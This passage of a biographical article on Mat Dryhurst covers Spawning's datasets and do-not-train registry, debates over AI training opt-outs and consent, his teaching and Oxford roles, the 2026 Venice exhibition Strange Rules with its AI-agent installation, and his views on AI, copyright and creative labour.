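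Spawning also offered developers Source.Plus, a platform for finding and downloading images they could train on without infringing copyright. Open Future's *Source.plus* (2024) dates the platform to mid-May 2024. Unlike LAION, Spawning stored the images itself. According to Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus*, this spared museums and other institutions the cost of repeatedly serving their collections to scrapers.

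That November, Spawning released PD12M, a dataset of 12.4 million images selected from nearly 40 million, with captions written by software. All the images were in the public domain or under CC0, a notice by which owners give up their rights as far as the law allows. They came from Wikimedia Commons, cultural heritage organisations and the nature-observation site iNaturalist, according to Open Future's *PD12M* (2024). The accompanying paper called it the largest public-domain collection of its kind and said it was big enough to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.

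PD12M is about 0.2% of the size of LAION-5B, but a developer can use all of it without consulting a registry. It avoids the consent problem more than it solves it, because a nineteenth-century painter never agreed to AI training and a naturalist who chose CC0 years ago may not have had it in mind. Training on such works fits Dryhurst's remark about Rembrandt better than his argument that AI training needs people's consent.

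Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* reported that Spawning planned to follow the dataset with a public-domain image model that artists could adapt and own. Spawning's Hugging Face page lists five datasets and no public models.

### Opting out or opting in

Critics object that opt-outs leave it to artists to refuse, so an artist who never hears of the registry is treated as having given permission. Rasin (2025), in a law journal, called such schemes "an empty promise to creators" that let companies keep using unlicensed work while appearing to comply with the law.

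In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024), the composer Ed Newton-Rex argued in detail against opt-outs. He had published music on at least eight services, as well as sheet music and articles elsewhere. He wanted to refuse training on all of it but doubted that he could even find every copy. He argued that a central registry with automatic matching wouldn't solve this, because the software would miss altered copies, live bootlegs and screenshots of text. Each new work would also need a new refusal.

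He also argued that small creators are the most likely to miss their chance to refuse. According to Cloudflare's figures from July 2024, four of the ten most visited sites on its network blocked AI bots, compared with about 3% of the top million. By Spawning's own figures, a few large partners likewise supplied nearly all the refusals.

Newton-Rex's evidence about what creators want is less conclusive. He cited a survey of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said AI developers must ask permission. He compared this with the music library AudioSparx, where only 10% of members opted out of a training deal with Stability AI. He attributed the gap to people not knowing that they could refuse. That is probably part of the reason, but someone can want to be asked and still intend to say yes.

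On launch day, Dryhurst told Input, "I believe more will ultimately opt in than out," provided that AI companies first showed artists some respect. Mostaque made a similar prediction. This addresses developers' fear of losing their training data, but it doesn't help an artist who wants to refuse and has hundreds of pictures to find. The prediction also remains untested, since Spawning publicised its count of refusals but does not seem to have published a comparable count of permissions.

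He had a better answer to the complaint about effort, which was that artists could state their wishes once and Spawning would pass them to every developer. He admitted to VentureBeat that anyone could scrape the web and that complete enforcement was impossible, but he thought most people would use a few models from large organisations, which had little reason to ignore a list already prepared for them. Most of those organisations built their own systems instead, so artists never got the single form he had in mind.

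In projects such as *The Call*, Dryhurst and Herndon had followed the stricter rule of opting in. Spawning started from a list of 5.8 billion addresses that was already public, so it was too late to ask every owner first, but it could offer an opt-out immediately. Newton-Rex pointed out the risk that accepting an opt-out also seems to excuse earlier training.

### Where Spawning stands now

In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a January 2026 policy brief for the think tank Open Future, Paul Keller wrote that Spawning had apparently stopped operating in summer 2025 and that its registry and ai.txt were no longer available. Keller had followed Spawning since its early campaigns, and his brief is the clearest statement about its present state.

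Other evidence mostly agrees. Spawning last updated its datasets on Hugging Face on 14 July 2025. The Institute for Ethics in AI's profile of Dryhurst says that Spawning "attempted to build" a permissions protocol for the whole web, and that its tools influenced discussions of AI policy. However, the catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* lists a new feature for Have I Been Trained, Face Reveal, on 14 September 2025. Someone was apparently still working on the site then, although the entry also describes it as under maintenance. Neither Dryhurst nor Meyer seems to have announced that the company has closed, and the two still build software together.

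Losing the registry matters more than losing an ordinary website. A robots.txt file stays on its owner's server whatever happens to anyone else, but the illustrator's refusal was an entry in Spawning's database. If the database goes offline, a developer who wants to respect the refusal has nowhere to look it up.

No common replacement existed when Keller wrote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had started a group in January 2025 to agree on how website owners should state their wishes about AI. Spawning had joined Open Future's work on the subject, and the group used a vocabulary from Open Future as its first draft. The group's members then disagreed about several things.

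- Publishers wanted to refuse AI summaries of their pages as well as training, while AI developers and some public-interest groups objected.
- Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing AI uses, but companies that run search engines replied that search itself now depends on AI.
- Some members wanted one category that covered all automated analysis, so that owners could refuse uses nobody had invented yet. Others thought this would block too many legitimate ones.

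By the end of 2025 the group had cut its draft to two categories, training foundation models and traditional search, but had not settled on either. Meanwhile, Cloudflare published its own set of signals in September 2025 and was testing a way for sites to charge crawlers, and a group of mostly US publishers released the Really Simple Licensing standard. Keller, an editor of the IETF draft, worried that these systems would favour large publishers over individual users and researchers. He thought a single opt-out system was now unrealistic, but that the various systems should at least define their terms the same way.

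European law still gives opt-outs some force. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt. In December 2025 the European Commission began a consultation on which other opt-out methods signatories should follow. It based the questions on a May 2025 study that still included ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry.

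## Teaching, podcasting and present roles

Dryhurst also taught, gave talks and consulted throughout these years. In *On redesigning the system*, he told the musician Tom Krell (2019) that he and Herndon made their living mainly from concerts and, increasingly, commissions from art spaces. Herndon was the public face of the music, so she risked more than he did by criticising the platforms that promoted it. He thought his teaching job practically required him to "ruffle feathers".

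He taught at the Clive Davis Institute of Recorded Music, a part of New York University (NYU) with a site in Berlin. Breaker, a magazine about blockchains, reported that his classes there covered the global music business. He was teaching at NYU by February 2019. That November, a biography of Dryhurst from the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW) listed two more schools: the Strelka Institute in Moscow and the European Graduate School, which holds its courses in Switzerland and Malta.

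All three posts have probably ended. The Institute for Ethics in AI's profile of Dryhurst lists the NYU and European Graduate School posts as past roles and doesn't mention Strelka, which suspended its work in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Dryhurst also had a role at Resonate, a music-streaming co-operative that used a blockchain and aimed to pay musicians a fair rate for each play. Smith described him as an adviser in 2017, and Krell called him a board member in 2019, so he may have joined the board later. According to Breaker, he also proposed turning SoundCloud into a company owned by its community through blockchain tokens. This would have given musicians a say in the platform they had helped to build, something he had wanted since at least 2015.

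### From independence to interdependence

Dryhurst gave a talk called "Interdependent Music" at HKW in November 2019. He had already made the same argument to Krell that February, without using the word "interdependent".

Musicians on the independent labels of the 1980s and 1990s still depended on one another. Hobbyists who cared about a style of music formed a community, labels found musicians there, and venues and festivals followed the labels. Dryhurst told Krell that online platforms had worn this system away and left only the ideal of independence. Any musician can now release music alone, but must then compete without the bargaining power of a group.

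Dryhurst thought this mostly helped people who were already rich. A star such as Kanye West could send scouts to see what unknown musicians were doing, hire producers to combine the best ideas, and keep the profits. He called this a "trickle-up ideas economy". He criticised DJing for a similar reason: DJs earn money by playing other people's music at a time when few people buy it. He said he objected to the system, not to ordinary working DJs.

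He proposed instead that musicians share money and decisions. He told Krell that if his friends pooled their earnings and invested them strategically, "we'd all be wealthy". Pooling alone wouldn't increase their total earnings, but together they might be able to buy a rehearsal space and stop paying rent, or all refuse a bad contract. The choirs in *The Call* later bargained over their recordings as a group for the same reason.

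He was interested in blockchains partly as a way to organise this kind of ownership. He told Breaker that a community could issue tokens that gave its members shares in physical property, and that the political left had overlooked the idea. He knew that property investors could use the same tokens to gentrify a neighbourhood. He also complained that the people running many well-funded music projects thought adding a token made their projects revolutionary.

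Krell objected that artists who stop playing by the platforms' rules expose themselves to a brutal market. Dryhurst agreed that it was "a big ask". Someone who leaves a Facebook group may find that their city no longer has anywhere else to meet, and he admitted that he and Herndon could experiment because they lived in Berlin and had an income. Still, he wanted artists to build alternatives together rather than withdraw.

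On 30 April 2020, he and Herndon started the podcast *Interdependence*. That November, they recorded a live episode at HKW with Frances Stonor Saunders, a historian known for her book on the CIA's secret funding of culture during the Cold War. Her subject fit their view that whoever runs and pays for a system shapes the art made in it. Neither Oxford nor LAS Art Foundation mentions the podcast in its 2026 biography of Dryhurst.

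### Oxford and the studio

Dryhurst has two roles at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and neither seems to be salaried.

The first is in the institute's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which supports people working on practical projects in AI ethics. LAS Art Foundation calls him an Accelerator Fellow, but the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Meet Our Fellows* lists him as one of seven Senior Fellows. The others include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang. The institute describes projects for several fellows but not for Dryhurst.

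He probably joined in early 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *All Pages* seems to list the programme's web pages in the order staff created them, and his profile comes between the agenda for a March 2026 conference and its write-up. According to the institute's *Join*, new fellows receive £2,000 a month for 6 or 12 months and do not become university employees. Senior Fellows may have different terms.

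He is also a Senior Research Associate at the Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab), which the philosopher Philipp Koralus founded in 2024. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funded the lab, according to Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024).

HAI Lab's *The Laboratory for Human-Centered AI* describes a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", in which philosophers and programmers work together to turn ideas into open-source software. One result is PyETR, a software package that models Koralus's theory of human reasoning. HAI Lab doesn't pay its associates, who do independent research and have to find their own funding. They can attend its seminars, use the university library and have a desk when one is free.

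Dryhurst still makes his art through Herndon Dryhurst Studio. He told Coeval Magazine that he and Herndon mostly run it themselves, with Ian Berman working on sound and Spawning co-founder Jordan Meyer on software. They bring in more people for large exhibitions.

In 2024 the two published *All Media is Training Data* with König Books. The book is a retrospective of their work and a statement of their views on AI and art. Dryhurst explained one of those views to Bauman that October. At the time, a model needed about 20 seconds on one graphics processor to make a three-minute song, nine times faster than anyone could listen to it. From this he concluded that the valuable and interesting work would move "upstream", from individual songs to the models that make them and the rules for using those models.

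### Protocol art and *Strange Rules*

Dryhurst argued for this kind of art as a curator of *Strange Rules*, an exhibition at Palazzo Diedo in Venice from 4 May to 22 November 2026. He organised it with Herndon, Adriana Rispoli and Hans Ulrich Obrist, the artistic director of the Serpentine. Right Click Save's *Change of Protocol* (2026) reported that it ran at the same time as the Venice Biennale.

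In their announcement on the art platform e-flux, the organisers said the rules that protocol artists work with include algorithms, AI models and social conventions. They reasoned that because the rules are the art, scientists who write such rules become artists, so they showed scientists' work alongside that of established artists such as Trevor Paglen and Philippe Parreno.

- The biologist Michael Levin showed flatworms that his experiments had caused to grow two heads. Dryhurst and Herndon saw this as protocol art because Levin had changed the instructions that cells follow when they build a body. Ocula's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst on AI Optimism* called the worms a seemingly "radical departure" for the pair.
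- The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley showed Picbreeder, a program that offers several images, lets the user pick one and mutates it to make the next set. By Dryhurst's account, Stanley was trying to breed a face when he ended up with a car, and decided that a fixed goal can get in the way of discovery.
- The collective terra0 had a project in the courtyard. Dryhurst told Coeval Magazine that the group owns a forest and is trying to teach it to govern itself.

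It is hard to say what this definition leaves out. Dryhurst has tried to narrow it. He told Bauman that makers of protocol art want a certain kind of interaction, whereas older art about systems relied more on chance. He told Meier that a protocol also differs from an algorithm because it leaves room for surprises, while an algorithm's author roughly knows what will come out. Holly+ meets both conditions, since its rules fixed whose voice people would use and how they would share the money, but not what they would sing. A highway code also meets both conditions, so they don't limit the definition to art. Dryhurst told Meier that he isn't sure the word "art" belongs in the name.

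While preparing the exhibition, he and Obrist asked people who affects culture more, those who build platforms like Instagram or those who post on them. He told Coeval Magazine that in over a hundred conversations, nobody chose the people who post. He then asked whether artists who want influence should build protocols, and said he had "never heard a coherent counter-argument".

One fairly good counter-argument is that Instagram's rules matter because billions of people use it, and an artist who designs better rules doesn't gain those users. Saga had original rules too, and it remained a side project.

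Dryhurst's influence also depends on the art world more than his theory suggests. In *Seven Worlds of Digital Art*, the media theorist Lev Manovich groups him and Herndon with artists who gain recognition through museums, biennials and critics, and says technical novelty alone matters little in that world.

### The Attention Guild

Dryhurst and Herndon's own work in the exhibition was the *Attention Guild*, an installation they designed with the architecture studio sub. The installation used AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Dryhurst told Coeval Magazine that it had two parts, the first of which took place in the building.

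1. Visitors talked on the ground floor in a space arranged like a parliament. The layout came partly from sacred harp singing, an American tradition in which singers sit in a square and face one another.
2. The installation captured what they said without recording who they were.
3. It passed this material to agents as context, meaning information they could draw on for a task. The agents had four missions connected with the studio's work.
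4. The agents debated above the visitors in a second parliament that mirrored the first.

*Starmirror* blended people's voices in a choir, which protects them more than removing names from their speech would. Even with names removed, a visitor who describes their job, their employer and a quarrel with their boss may be easy to identify from the words alone.

The second part would extend the installation beyond Venice. For example, a novelist whose agent sits idle for two hours a day could assign it to one of the studio's missions during that time, giving the studio free computing power. In return, her agent could search the studio's accumulated knowledge, including relevant conversations from the past six months, and report what Dryhurst and Herndon might think of her book. They would keep private matters out of the searchable material.

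Dryhurst called this "a gift economy of sorts" and compared it to BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also upload parts of it to others. But BitTorrent users all trade the same thing. Here the studio would choose the missions and what knowledge to share, and the novelist could not easily tell whether the studio's opinions were worth 60 hours of computing a month. A guild, his other model, would normally give members a say in such decisions.

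Dryhurst told Coeval Magazine that the software was essentially finished and that he hoped to release it within a few weeks or a month. He and Herndon do not seem to have announced a release since. This matters more than an ordinary delay because he also told the magazine that protocol artists "have to make things that work" and that gesturing at ideas was no longer enough. The part in the building met that standard, but the more original part, the exchange with outsiders, remains a proposal.

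He also said he wanted to build a permanent space of this kind, and that he and Herndon had a large show of new work planned in the United States for 2027.

### Public views on AI

In a 2026 interview with Meier, Dryhurst argued that most people's fears about AI are really fears about the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's screen time and sell it to advertisers. He defined slop, a common insult for AI-generated material, as "the media that attention networks prompt humans to make". By this definition, slop includes videos made by hand to copy a popular format, but may not include the work of someone who trains an unusual model.

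He thinks AI could even help people escape the attention economy. His main example was the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. In his summary, the models should not advertise or keep people talking longer than necessary. Facebook, by contrast, depended on advertising and tried to turn every interaction into a game. The example shows that an AI company can choose different aims from Facebook's, but the rest of the industry may not follow, because a developer that sold advertising would have the same reason to keep its users online.

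Dryhurst rejected the claim that AI is inherently authoritarian, and said he didn't regard the people running the main AI companies as authoritarians. He still thought critics were right to worry about so few people holding so much power, and he wanted two safeguards.

One was governments that understand the technology. He complained, based on his own conversations with elected officials, that politicians in Germany and Britain do not know what a transformer is (the design behind most large language models). A politician could regulate AI sensibly without knowing the term by relying on expert regulators, as ministers do with medicines, but his broader point was that the institutions lack this knowledge too.

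The other was open models, which anyone can download and run. If a few companies controlled all the best models, everyone else would have to accept their terms. Open models give people an alternative, although they also make misuse harder to prevent.

This leads to his most contentious view, on copyright. He told Meier that many people who worry about authoritarian AI also support copyright rules that would leave only a handful of companies able to train models, which he considers a contradiction. If developers had to license every work, only the richest could pay, which would exclude universities and volunteer groups.

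Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who argued against opt-outs, makes a strong case for the other side. He resigned from Stability AI in 2023 because it defended training on copyrighted work without permission. He objected that the resulting models compete with the people whose work they were trained on. On this view, it matters little to an illustrator whether she loses commissions to a giant company's model or a volunteer group's. If society wants more competition in AI, it could fund open developers directly instead of having artists supply their work for free.

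PD12M, Spawning's dataset of freely usable images, also weakens Dryhurst's prediction, since a small developer could train an image model on it without buying licences. His point is stronger for language models, which need enormous amounts of text and could provide little information about recent events if they were trained only on old books.

Dryhurst also wants to keep a role for permission. In 2024 he told Bauman that the best likely outcome was a "universal consent protocol", which would let people share models of themselves or keep their data out of AI models. If most people refused, small developers would face much the same shortage of training data as under strict copyright. His two positions are therefore compatible only if most people agree to share, as he predicted they would when Spawning launched.

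### Artist or creator

Dryhurst prefers to call himself a "creator". He told Meier that he adopted the word after someone wrote an article arguing that he and Herndon were not artists. He decided this was probably true by the writer's definition of art. He thinks that definition is about 300 years old and mostly obsolete, and that people before then saw painting a picture and building a boat as the same kind of activity. He also likes the word because it annoys people who associate it with TikTok.

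He gave a more direct defence to Bauman in 2024, when they discussed an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had argued that art comes from an artist's many choices, and that someone who types a short prompt makes very few. Dryhurst replied that musicians often try to reach a state where they aren't consciously choosing, and that people should need better evidence to say something isn't art than to say it is. He also distinguished prompting someone else's model from collecting data to train one's own. This distinction is his best answer to Chiang, because an artist who records choirs, writes their songbook and decides how a model may use their voices has made many choices.
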